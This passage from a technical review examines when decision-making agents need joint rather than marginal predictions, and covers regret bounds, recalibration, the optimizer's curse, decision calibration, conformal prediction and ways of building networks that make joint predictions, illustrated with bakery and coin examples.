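*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses epistemic neural networks to choose molecules in batches, where testing ten near-copies of one promising molecule risks ten failures for the same reason. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, warns that predictions of how people will move can contradict one another when they are made separately for each person and then combined. If two people meet in a corridor and each is equally likely to step left or right, combining their separate predictions predicts a collision half the time. According to the review, models that predict each person separately (marginal models) scale better to large numbers of people,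 which may explain why most early work used them.

A system that needs joint predictions does not always need a joint training loss. The weather model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) learns joint forecasts from a loss on the marginal distributions alone, which works because the model's design restricts how the forecasts can vary together. Osband and colleagues use joint log loss to assess a trained network but leave the choice of training loss to the designer.

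### Finding the informative action

The second example is the bandit with $K$ coins, all but one of them fair. An agent with perfect marginal predictions can only pick coins at random. Assume, in this agent's favour, that it recognises the unusual coin the moment it flips it. If that coin always lands heads, the agent flips fair coins $K-1$ times on average before finding it, and each of those flips adds 0.5 to its regret. If the coin always lands tails, finding it adds 0.5. Averaged over the two cases, the agent's regret is $K/4$, which is 25 with 100 coins. An agent with correct joint predictions flips the unusual coin first and has an average regret of $1/4$ for any $K$.

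"Perfect marginal predictions" here means predictions that are perfect before the agent has flipped anything. If a model's single predictions would also be correct after every possible history, then by the chain rule its joint predictions are correct too. The failing agent has no account of how its predictions would change after a flip.

Joint predictions for just two flips are enough to tell the unusual coin from a fair one. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Suppose a model gives calibrated predictions for pairs of independent outcomes at the same input. The true probability of outcome $y$ then varies around the model's prediction with variance

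$$\hat P(y)\,\big[\hat P(y \mid y) - \hat P(y)\big],$$

where $\hat P(y \mid y)$ is the model's probability for $y$ after seeing $y$ once. The rye loaf has a forecast of 0.5 that rises to 0.82 after one sell-out, so the variance is $0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.16$ and the standard deviation 0.4. This is exactly the distance from 0.5 to the two possible rates of 0.9 and 0.1. For the white loaf, whose forecast does not move, the variance is zero.

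To learn from data alone how much uncertainty comes from chance and how much from missing knowledge, a model needs two outcomes for the same input, such as labels from two people for one image. The vast majority of datasets have only one outcome per input, as *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) points out. A model can learn its total uncertainty from such data, but it can separate chance from missing knowledge only if its designer assumes something about how the data arise. Bayesian methods and ensembles rely on such assumptions. Johnson and colleagues show a case in which an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model of unknown functions) both become confident and wrong because the true function does not fit their assumptions.

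Predicting repeated outcomes at one input is also not enough when trying one option informs a decision about another, as with the bagels at the market stall.

### What an agent has to remember

Wen and colleagues next consider an agent that only makes predictions and whose choices do not affect the data. The aim is to predict each outcome, one at a time, as well as an exact Bayesian would. Marginal predictions are not enough for this if the agent has to learn as it goes without rereading old data.

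In the earlier example of the bag of coins, suppose someone else now draws the coins. Coin A has landed heads once in two flips, and coin B has landed heads 50 times in 100. The correct forecast is 0.5 for both. After one more head, the forecast should rise to 0.6 for coin A but only to 0.505 for coin B. An agent that stored only its two forecasts cannot make both updates correctly, because it lacks information about joint outcomes. The probability that the next two flips both land heads is 0.30 for coin A and 0.252 for coin B.

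The theorem makes this general. Let $D_t$ be the data up to time $t$ and $\theta_t$ whatever the agent has stored by then. The agent computes $\theta_{t+1}$ from $\theta_t$, the new observation and the time. If the divergences of its single predictions from time $t$ to the end add up to at most $\epsilon$, then

$$I(Y_{t+1:T};\, \theta_t \mid X_{t:T-1}) \;\ge\; I(Y_{t+1:T};\, D_t \mid X_{t:T-1}) - \epsilon,$$

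where $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in log loss on one quantity from knowing another. The left-hand side is what the agent's memory reveals about all the future outcomes together, and the right-hand side is what the full data would reveal, less $\epsilon$ nats.

The proof applies the chain rule to the future outcomes. The error of the best joint prediction from $\theta_t$ is the error on the next outcome plus the error on the rest, given $\theta_t$ and the new observation. The agent computes $\theta_{t+1}$ from $\theta_t$ and that observation, so predicting the rest from $\theta_{t+1}$ alone cannot give a smaller error. Repeating this step up to time $T$ shows that the joint error, which is the information the agent has lost, is at most the sum of the single errors, and that sum is at most $\epsilon$.

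As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can satisfy the theorem trivially by storing the whole dataset. It can then retrain from scratch after every observation without ever computing a joint prediction. The theorem is therefore informative only about agents with limited memory or computation, such as a network that takes one training step per observation and discards the data. It also concerns only what information the memory contains. An agent could hold all the required information in a form from which it cannot easily produce a joint prediction, so the theorem is weaker than Wen and colleagues' summary that such an agent must be able to generate accurate joint predictions.

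A more practical benefit, described by Kirsch and colleagues, is that dividing one joint probability by another gives an updated prediction without retraining. For the rye loaf, dividing the probability of selling out on two days (0.41) by the probability of selling out on one (0.5) gives an updated forecast of 0.82 after one sell-out. The update is only as good as the joint prediction, and after their first experiments, Kirsch and colleagues doubted that current methods are accurate enough for large networks.

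### A bound on regret

The main theorem concerns a bandit with $K$ actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The actions may be related, so that trying one is informative about others. The agent uses an approximate form of Thompson sampling, the method of drawing one possible environment from the posterior and acting as if it were true. In each round the agent

1. simulates $\tau$ imaginary outcomes for every action from its joint prediction;
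2. draws a set of average rewards from the exact posterior that those outcomes would produce if they were real data;
3. takes the action with the highest average in that draw.

If the expected KL divergence of the joint prediction is at most $\epsilon$ in every round, then

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}KT\ln K} \;+\; \frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}\,T \;+\; \sqrt{2\epsilon}\,T.$$

The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, which Lu and colleagues also derive. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, it is 339, or 0.034 per round, and this average falls as $T$ grows. The other two terms are fixed amounts per round. The last is the loss from errors in the joint prediction, and it has the same form as the guarantee for a single decision. At $\epsilon = 0.005$, it is 0.1 per round.

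The middle term remains even if the joint prediction is perfect, because the agent infers the average rewards from only $\tau$ imaginary outcomes per action and so has a sampling error. Since rewards are 0 or 1, regret cannot exceed 1 per round, but $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ exceeds 1 when $\tau$ is below $K^2/2$. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for ten actions with fewer than 50 imaginary outcomes per action, or for a hundred actions with fewer than 5,000.

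This does not match Wen and colleagues' statement that good predictions over on the order of $K$ steps are enough. In their discussion, they set $\tau$ to at least $K/\epsilon$, which reduces the middle term to $\sqrt{K\epsilon/2}$ per round. This term is below 1 only if $\epsilon < 2/K$, which again makes $\tau$ more than $K^2/2$.

The mismatch comes from a loose step in the proof and is easy to repair. The proof needs a limit on the largest of $K$ estimation errors, and it uses the sum of all of them. The largest error is also no more than the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Each squared error averages at most $1/(2\tau)$, so the middle term can be $\sqrt{K/(2\tau)}$ instead. For ten actions, the two versions compare as follows:

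| Imaginary outcomes per action | Printed term, per round | Tighter term, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.24 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With the tighter term, a fixed level of regret per round requires $\tau$ to grow only in proportion to $K$, which supports the original statement. This is still an upper bound, so fewer outcomes may be enough. Raising $\tau$ shrinks the middle term but can increase the last, because the divergence over a longer sequence is never smaller than over a shorter one.

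The last term reflects a real risk. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that a constant error in the posterior, however small, can make regret grow in proportion to $T$. In one of the paper's constructions, the approximation always gives slightly too much probability to the worse of two actions, so the agent keeps choosing it at a constant rate. In another, the approximation never lets the agent choose the better action, so the agent never discovers the mistake. Occasional random choices can fix the second failure under some measures of error, but not the first, where the agent already explores too much.

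Regret can grow much more slowly than the bound allows. Once the exact posterior has concentrated on the best action, an approximation that gives probability $\delta$ to another action has a KL divergence of about $-\ln(1-\delta)$. With a divergence of 0.005, the agent can then choose the wrong action in 0.5% of rounds, for a regret of at most 0.005 per round, which is one-twentieth of the 0.1 that the bound allows.

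A different rule for choosing actions can prevent regret from growing linearly. In *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) have the agent choose the action whose posterior has the highest upper quantile, where the quantile level rises towards 1 more slowly than in the standard rule. They prove that regret then grows at about $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, if the KL divergence between the exact and approximate posteriors stays below a constant in both directions. Bounding it in only one direction is not enough. Log loss controls only one direction, so a good joint score does not by itself meet their condition. Their analysis also treats beliefs about each action separately, so it does not cover related actions like the bakery's shop and stall.

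### A test for practice

Marginal predictions are enough for a one-off choice whose payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one outcome. If $r(a, y_{1:\tau}) = \sum_t r_t(a, y_t)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(a, y_{1:\tau})] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[r_t(a, y_t)],$$

and each expectation on the right uses only one marginal distribution. This is true however strongly the outcomes depend on one another. A bakery that supplies two shops from separate stocks can decide each shop's order from that shop's forecast, even if rain keeps customers away from both.

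If the shops share one van-load of spare loaves, which can restock only one of them, the total payoff is no longer the sum of a separate payoff for each shop. Suppose each shop runs out on 20% of days. Both run out on 4% of days if their sales are independent, and on 20% if they always run out together. A second van-load helps only on days when both run out, so the owner needs the joint prediction to decide whether it is worthwhile.

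A single guess can also require joint predictions. In an example from *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), 70% of the objects in a container are black and the rest white, and 60% are spheres and the rest cylinders. Someone has to guess the colour and shape of an object drawn at random. Guessing "white sphere" wins 540 if right and loses 50 if wrong, and the other guesses have much smaller stakes. "White sphere" is the best guess if more than about 9% of the objects are white spheres, but the separate percentages for colour and shape are consistent with any share from 0 to 30%.

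An agent that chooses repeatedly also needs joint predictions, even when the total reward is a sum. If it had to commit to all ten flips in advance, it would expect 5 heads from either the fair coin or the unknown one, and marginal predictions would be enough. The unknown coin is worth more only because the agent can switch coins after the first flip, so its later choices can depend on earlier outcomes. The agent needs joint predictions over repeated trials of each action, and also across actions if trying one reveals something about the others.

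Some repeated decisions need only marginal predictions. An owner who saw the full demand for bread every day, regardless of batch size, would have no reason to bake extra loaves to learn about demand. Since bread does not keep, the owner could retrain a network on all past records each night and choose the next batch from the marginal prediction alone.

Predictions that are adequate for one decision may be misused for another. *Safe Probability* (2016) allows a decision-maker who needs only an expected value to leave the rest of the distribution unspecified, or fill it in arbitrarily, as long as nobody uses those parts. The bakery's network for setting each shop's order could meet that condition for years, then stop meeting it when the owner uses the network to decide which product to try next.

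## Calibrating single predictions

A bakery owner who uses wrong probabilities will bake the wrong number of loaves, even where marginal predictions are enough. The same errors carry over into joint predictions. Neural networks often give probabilities that do not match observed frequencies. Recalibration corrects those probabilities after training, without changing the network.

### Correcting a trained network

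Suppose the bakery takes every order a day in advance, so the owner sees the full demand. For each day $t$ the network predicts a distribution, in which $F_t(y)$ is the probability that demand will be at most $y$ loaves. Malik and colleagues correct such predictions in four steps:

1. Set aside $N$ days that the network did not see in training.
2. For each of these days, compute $F_t(y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the demand that occurred.
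3. For each probability level $p$, find the share of days on which this number was at most $p$:
$$\hat P(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[F_t(y_t) \le p].$$
4. Fit an increasing function $R$ to these shares, and use $R(F_t(y))$ in place of $F_t(y)$.

For a calibrated network, $\hat P(p)$ is close to $p$ at every level. Suppose instead that demand stays within the network's 90% level on only 75 of 100 held-out days. Then $R(0.9)$ is 0.75, and recalibration lowers a predicted 90% chance of needing at most 60 loaves to 75%. To cover demand on 90% of days, the owner has to bake more, perhaps as many loaves as the network had predicted would be enough on 97% of days. Platt scaling, a popular recalibration method for yes-or-no outcomes, fits a logistic curve to the network's output.

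The next step is to repeat the comparison on a third set of days, used neither for training nor for fitting $R$. Malik and colleagues plot the observed shares against the predicted levels and add up the squared gaps. Large gaps on the new days may mean that $R$ has fitted chance patterns. With 100 held-out days, an observed share of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. An agent that keeps learning has to split all its data afresh, retrain the network and refit $R$ after each round of data, because its new policy leads to states that were rare in the old data.

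A single correction for all inputs can only fix errors that the inputs share. If the network's distributions are too narrow on weekdays and too wide at weekends, the two errors may cancel in step 3, and $R$ will then correct neither. Malik and colleagues also correct each output separately, which cannot fix a wrong dependence between outputs.

### Experiments with recalibrated agents

In 2019, Malik and colleagues tested recalibration on bandits, stock control and simulated robots. Networks and planning methods have changed a lot since then, so the size of the gains they measured is mainly of historical interest.

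The bandit experiments used LinUCB, an algorithm that uses a description of each case to choose an action. It models each action's average reward as a linear function of that description and picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, a high quantile of what the reward might be. The table gives total reward over 2,000 cases, averaged over ten runs.

| Problem | LinUCB | Recalibrated LinUCB | Best possible |
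|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176 | 1,175 | 1,202 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration made no difference on the synthetic problems, where the linear assumption holds and the predictions were already sound. It helped on the real datasets, although the error margins overlap for Mushroom. Even the recalibrated agent earned only half of the possible reward on Census and a sixth on Adult, because a linear model cannot represent these problems well and recalibration does not make it more flexible. In the Covertype cases that Malik and colleagues examined, where only the recalibrated agent chose correctly, the original agent had underestimated the reward of the best action and overestimated the reward of the action it chose. Some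 of the gain may therefore have come from better estimates of average reward rather than better exploration.

The stock control experiment used sales of the 100 best-selling items at a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network predicted sales over the next five days, and the agent simulated 5,000 random sequences of orders and placed the first order from the best sequence. The agent aimed to minimise the number of units wasted plus those customers wanted but could not buy.

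| | Recalibrated | Original | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Units short | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

The simple rule kept stock at 1.5 times expected demand. Recalibration lowered the total by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%, which does not match its table). The original agent ordered too little, and recalibrating it cut shortages by almost half but more than doubled waste. The training data and the test both used past sales as the measure of demand, so neither included customers who had found the shelf empty.

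The third test used simulated robots controlled by an agent that plans with an ensemble of networks predicting the next state. Malik and colleagues added a correction for each state variable and refitted it after every trial. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, using half as many samples as the previous leading method. On two other tasks, it did at least as well as the original agent. The plots show the highest reward reached so far, so any later decline would not appear in them.

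### A theorem about average value

Malik and colleagues support these results with a theorem: a policy has the same value under the true dynamics as under any calibrated model of them. "Value" here means the value function averaged over states, weighted by the share of time $\sigma_\pi(s)$ that the policy $\pi$ spends in each state $s$ in the long run. In the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the average value $V(\pi)$ satisfies

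$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma_\pi}[R(s)] + \gamma V(\pi), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V(\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma_\pi}[R(s)]}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R(s)$ is now the reward in state $s$. A calibrated model predicts each next state with the right overall frequency, so it leads to the same answer.

The theorem is correct, but a very poor model can satisfy its calibration condition. One such model ignores both the current state and the action and always predicts each next state with its long-run frequency. It is calibrated, so it gives exactly the right average value. An agent could get the same number without any model by dividing its average reward so far by $1-\gamma$.

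Calibration alone is not enough for choosing between actions. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the agent has tried them equally often. A model that forecasts 50% for both is calibrated, since half of all trials succeed, and its forecasts give the correct value of the current policy, 0.5 per trial. But they give the agent no reason to prefer the first action. If the agent starts choosing the first action on 80% of trials for some other reason, the success rate rises to 74% and the model is no longer calibrated. Recalibrating would change both forecasts to 74%, so the agent still could not tell which action is better.

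The proof defines calibration on data from the policy being evaluated, but planning compares policies that the agent has not yet followed. The theorem therefore does not support Malik and colleagues' suggestion that calibration makes it easier to choose the best policy. In the example, checking each action's forecasts separately would solve the problem. With many kinds of input, this approach requires calibration within many overlapping groups, which takes much more data. It also cannot be used to check forecasts for an action in situations where the agent never tries that action.

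### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest estimate introduces a further error, even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose three new pastries would each leave profit unchanged, and the owner's estimates of the changes have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the owner expects a gain of 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With 30 such pastries, the false gain averages about 2.04. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, or winner's curse.

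Real differences between the options reduce the error. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original article on the curse reports that with three options one standard deviation apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original article understated the two shortfalls as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

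An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. To avoid the curse, the decision-maker needs the true value to be right on average given the estimates. The posterior mean $m_i = \mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid D]$ of option $i$'s true value $\mu_i$ has this property by definition, where $D$ is all the data. The chosen option $\hat\imath$ depends only on the data, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{\hat\imath} \mid D] = m_{\hat\imath},$$

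and there is no disappointment on average, however many options there are.

This holds only if the posterior is correct. Suppose 30 options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate adds noise with variance 1. The highest estimate averages 2.89, but the true value of that option averages 1.44. A Bayesian with the right prior halves the estimate and so expects 1.44 on average. A Bayesian who assumes a prior variance of 9 multiplies it by 0.9 and expects 2.60.

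Both of them pick the same option, because multiplying every estimate by the same number does not change their order. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out that regret depends only on which option the decision-maker picks, not on its estimate. In the paper's simulations of experiments with several treatments, uncorrected estimates worked best for keeping regret low, but other methods predicted the winner's performance better when the differences were small. The size of the estimate matters when the owner must decide whether the winner is good enough to justify switching. The correction can also change the choice itself if some estimates are noisier than others. With the prior above, an estimate of 3 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with noise variance 1 shrinks to 1, so the second option now ranks higher.

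### False gains from accurate models

More data reduces errors from noise but does not remove errors from the form of the model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with no noise and unlimited data. An outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as a dose increases from 0 to 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin fits the data very well, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. The fitted line is highest at a dose of 1, where it predicts 0.995 but the true outcome is 0.

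Choosing the dose on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other does not help, since both halves give the same line. Bastani and colleagues call the model well calibrated because it is so accurate, but it is badly wrong for the highest 1% of doses, which are the ones the optimiser chooses. These doses have little effect on a calibration score averaged over all the data.

They also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using an artificial population in which no placement rule could raise employment above the level achieved by random placement. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other placements, gave estimated gains of about 60%. Published gains for real programmes ranged from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not imply that those programmes had no effect, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that do not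 rely on such a model. But evaluating decisions with a model is widespread. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model and then optimised a decision with it, 53 evaluated the result with a model, and 35 of those used the same model for both steps.

The agent can instead evaluate a new policy using only outcomes that occurred. If its past actions were partly random and it knows how likely it was to take each one, it can keep the trials where the new policy would have done the same and divide each outcome by that probability. In the two-action example, the agent took the first action on half of the trials and succeeded on 90% of those. These successes make up 45% of all trials, and dividing by one half gives the correct value of 0.9, although the model's forecast was 50%. The method is unbiased if the agent chose the new policy without using these trials, but it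 becomes very noisy when there are many actions.

### Calibration and swap regret

Calibration does guarantee something to a person who acts on forecasts without influencing what they are about. Swap regret is the most that a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another:

$$\text{SR} = \max_{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(\sigma(a), y) - U(a, y)\big],$$

where $a$ is the action taken on the forecast, $U$ the payoff, $y$ the outcome, and $\sigma$ a rule such as "whenever you left the umbrella at home, take it". Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, use this case as an illustration. The forecast is 20% on half of days and 80% on the rest, and the decision-maker takes an umbrella on the second kind of day and earns 1 if this matches the weather. If the forecasts are calibrated, the average payoff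 is 0.8 and no replacement improves it. Now suppose that it actually rains on 60% of the days with a 20% forecast. Taking the umbrella on those days would raise the payoff from 0.4 to 0.6, so the swap regret is 0.1.

Bairaktari and colleagues credit Foster and Vohra with showing that forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who acts as though they were true has any swap regret, whatever their payoffs. Swap regret only compares choices based on the same forecasts, so it doesn't measure what someone loses when the forecasts leave out information. For example, someone who relies on the base-rate forecaster's constant 50% has no swap regret but still makes the wrong choice about the umbrella half the time.

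Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so a user needs to know how much payoff they could lose by trusting the forecasts. The most common measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average absolute gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. For payoffs between 0 and 1, swap regret is at most twice this error, so an error of 0.05 limits the loss to 0.1.

Estimating the largest possible swap regret directly from data does not work. If every forecast in a sample is a different number, each has only one outcome to compare it with, and one can always find a better action in hindsight. Bairaktari and colleagues show that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can appear to have a swap regret of at least 1/9 in samples of any size. They propose that users round forecasts before acting, so that many outcomes share the same rounded forecast. They define a measure that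 limits swap regret for anyone who rounds this way. Its estimation error shrinks with the number $T$ of samples at a rate of about $T^{-1/2}$, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for the best earlier measures with the same guarantee. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as much data instead of 1,000.

### Decision calibration

These results concern yes-or-no outcomes. With many possible outcomes, full calibration means that among all inputs given a particular list of probabilities, the outcomes follow that list. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, and so does the data needed to check them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore require only that the forecasts be right about the consequences of decisions. For a set of loss functions $\ell$, and for every decision rule $\delta$ that would be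 best under one of them, a decision-calibrated forecast $\hat p$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\big],$$

where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the forecast and $Y$ is the real one.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives some patients a 60% chance of having a disease and an equal number an 80% chance, when the true rate is 70% in both groups. The forecasts are not calibrated, but a doctor who treats everyone above 50% treats both groups and correctly expects 70% of them to have the disease. A doctor who treats only patients above 75% expects 80% of them to have the disease when 70% do, so the forecasts are not decision-calibrated for that doctor.

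Under this condition, a user whose loss function is in the set cannot do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss in the set, and can calculate the average loss in advance. Zhao and colleagues prove that if users choose among at most $K$ actions, the data required grows only polynomially with $K$ and the number of outcomes. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for the division of forecasts among $K$ actions that produces the largest average errors, then shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's error.

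They tested it on images of skin lesions in seven categories, with 500 random loss functions and three actions. After about five rounds, the gap between expected and actual loss was smaller than with two standard recalibration methods, though the losses fell only slightly. The main benefit was that a hospital would know more accurately what loss to expect. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, the improvement was smaller and the algorithm was more prone to overfitting.

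Later work has strengthened the case for decision calibration but also found limits. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, consider a cautious user who knows only that the forecasts meet some calibration condition and wants the best worst-case result under that condition. If the condition is weak, this user should adjust the forecasts before acting. Once the forecasts are decision-calibrated for that user, the best policy is to act as if they were true, as with full calibration. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration can require an impractical amount of computation even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues' practical version searches for the worst errors by gradient descent, which may miss them.

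Forecasting one round at a time, with no assumption about how outcomes arise, is harder still. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that with enough possible outcomes, the number of rounds needed to reduce calibration error to $\epsilon$ grows exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$. An alternative goal is to keep swap regret low for every user without full calibration. According to *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026), a guarantee of this kind would itself be a breakthrough in calibration if it did not depend on the number of actions and improved fast enough with time. It therefore makes sense to decide which choices the forecasts are for before trying to calibrate them.

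### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. It gives each held-out example a score, such as 1 minus the probability the network gave the true outcome. With 99 held-out examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new input contains every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

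If the threshold is 0.8 and the network gives "sold out by noon" a probability of 0.67, "sold out by closing" 0.24 and "loaves left over" 0.09, the set contains the first two. The 90% guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, as long as the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But the guarantee is an average over inputs, so it is also met by sets that always contain the true outcome on 80% of days and contain it only half the time on the other 20%.

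The set does not show which of its members is more likely, so the owner cannot use it to compare expected profits. Hullman and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to maximise average payoff has no single best way to use a prediction set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves, by contrast, that prediction sets are the right form of uncertainty estimate for a cautious person, who wants to maximise the payoff they can count on with a given probability. It also proves that this person's best policy is to choose the action whose lowest payoff across the outcomes in the set is highest.

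Such caution can lower the average reward over repeated choices. Given a choice between a certain reward of 0.1 and a fair coin flip that yields 1 for heads and 0 for tails, this person would take the 0.1 because a 90% set for the coin includes tails. That choice gives up 0.4 on average. An agent that explores also breaks exchangeability whenever it changes its policy. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold after each miss to account for changing data, but their sets still do not rank the outcomes they contain.

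### When a correct ranking is enough

Malik and colleagues concede that a model with wrong probabilities may still work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly by expected reward. This is true by definition for a single choice from a fixed list, with nothing to learn for later. It also explains why recalibration sometimes doesn't change the agent's choice. If every action has a reward of 1 for success, applying the same increasing correction to all the probabilities doesn't change which action ranks highest.

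A model can rank probabilities correctly and still choose the worse option if the probabilities themselves are wrong. Suppose a cake sells half the time for a profit of 10 and a tart sells 80% of the time for a profit of 6. The cake has the higher expected profit, 5 compared with 4.8. A model that gives the cake a 50% chance of selling and the tart 90% ranks the probabilities correctly, but it values the tart at 5.4 and chooses it. The stock-control agent made a similar mistake, because the best order depends on how much demand is likely to exceed each possible quantity.

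An agent can rank expected rewards correctly and still make the wrong decision about whether to explore. In the two-coin example with ten flips, suppose the known coin lands heads 80% of the time. The other always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Trying the unknown coin first lowers the expected reward by 0.3 on that flip but raises it by 0.1 on each of the other nine, for a net gain of 0.6. An agent that believes the known coin lands heads 95% of the time still ranks the two coins correctly for the next flip, but it calculates a net loss of 0.225 and never tries the unknown coin.

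Correcting the forecast for the known coin from 95% to 80% would fix this mistake, but it would not help an agent that treats the unknown coin's flips as independent, because that agent's 50% forecast for the first flip is already right.

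## Building a network that makes joint predictions

An agent can learn from the first flip of a coin only if its network's predictions for the first and second flips depend on each other. Nearly all methods for producing such predictions draw one plausible prediction function at random, use that same function for every input, and average over many draws. If $z$ is the random quantity that picks the function, the joint prediction is

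$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau \mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \hat P(y_t \mid x_t, z)\right].$$

Osband and colleagues call $z$ the epistemic index, and they call any network that takes it as an extra input an epistemic neural network. In an ensemble of ten networks, for example, $z$ is a random number from 1 to 10 that picks a member.

The order of multiplying and averaging matters. For the rye loaf, one function gives a 90% chance of selling out each day and an equally plausible one gives 10%. Multiplying within each function and then averaging gives the correct chance of two sell-outs in a row, 0.41, while averaging first and then multiplying gives 0.25. The missing 0.16 is the covariance between the two days' probabilities across the functions, and a system that stores only the averages cannot recover it. Drawing a new function for each input causes the same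 error.

### Distributions over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so each draw of the weights gives one function. The exact posterior over the weights is feasible to compute only for tiny networks, and methods differ in how they approximate it.

Bayes by backprop gives each weight its own normal distribution, which roughly doubles the number of parameters. Training adjusts the means and variances to lower the expected log loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Because the method treats the weights as independent, it tends to underestimate their variance. If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each only 19% of its true variance. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) add in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to express knowledge about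 a function as a prior on its weights.

Stochastic-gradient MCMC adds noise to the training steps so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings instead of settling on one. Snapshots of the weights serve as samples from the posterior. With unlimited time the method would recover the exact posterior, but a short run may cover only a small part of it. In *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a set of small synthetic problems, it made the best joint predictions but needed orders of magnitude more computation than competing methods.

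The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and fits a normal distribution around its weights, using the curvature of the loss to estimate how far each weight could plausibly move. For a million weights, the full covariance matrix would have a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify it. Last-layer methods go further by fixing all the earlier layers and treating the last layer as a small statistical model whose inputs are the features those layers compute. This takes little compute, but it ignores any uncertainty about the features themselves. If the earlier layers give Sundays and Mondays the same features, the network's predictions for the two days will be equally uncertain, even if the bakery has never opened on a Sunday.

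### Dropout and repeated data

Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, and each pattern of missing units, called a mask, gives a slightly different function. A joint prediction requires using the same mask for every input. Training takes about as much computation as training one ordinary network, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) gives this as one reason for the method's popularity.

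But the variation comes from the dropout masks, whose distribution does not depend on the data. In their 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues prove that with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This is because training minimises the average loss, which duplication does not change. In the earlier example, coin B's 50 heads in 100 flips are equivalent to fifty copies of coin A's one head in two flips, so dropout gives both coins the same uncertainty.

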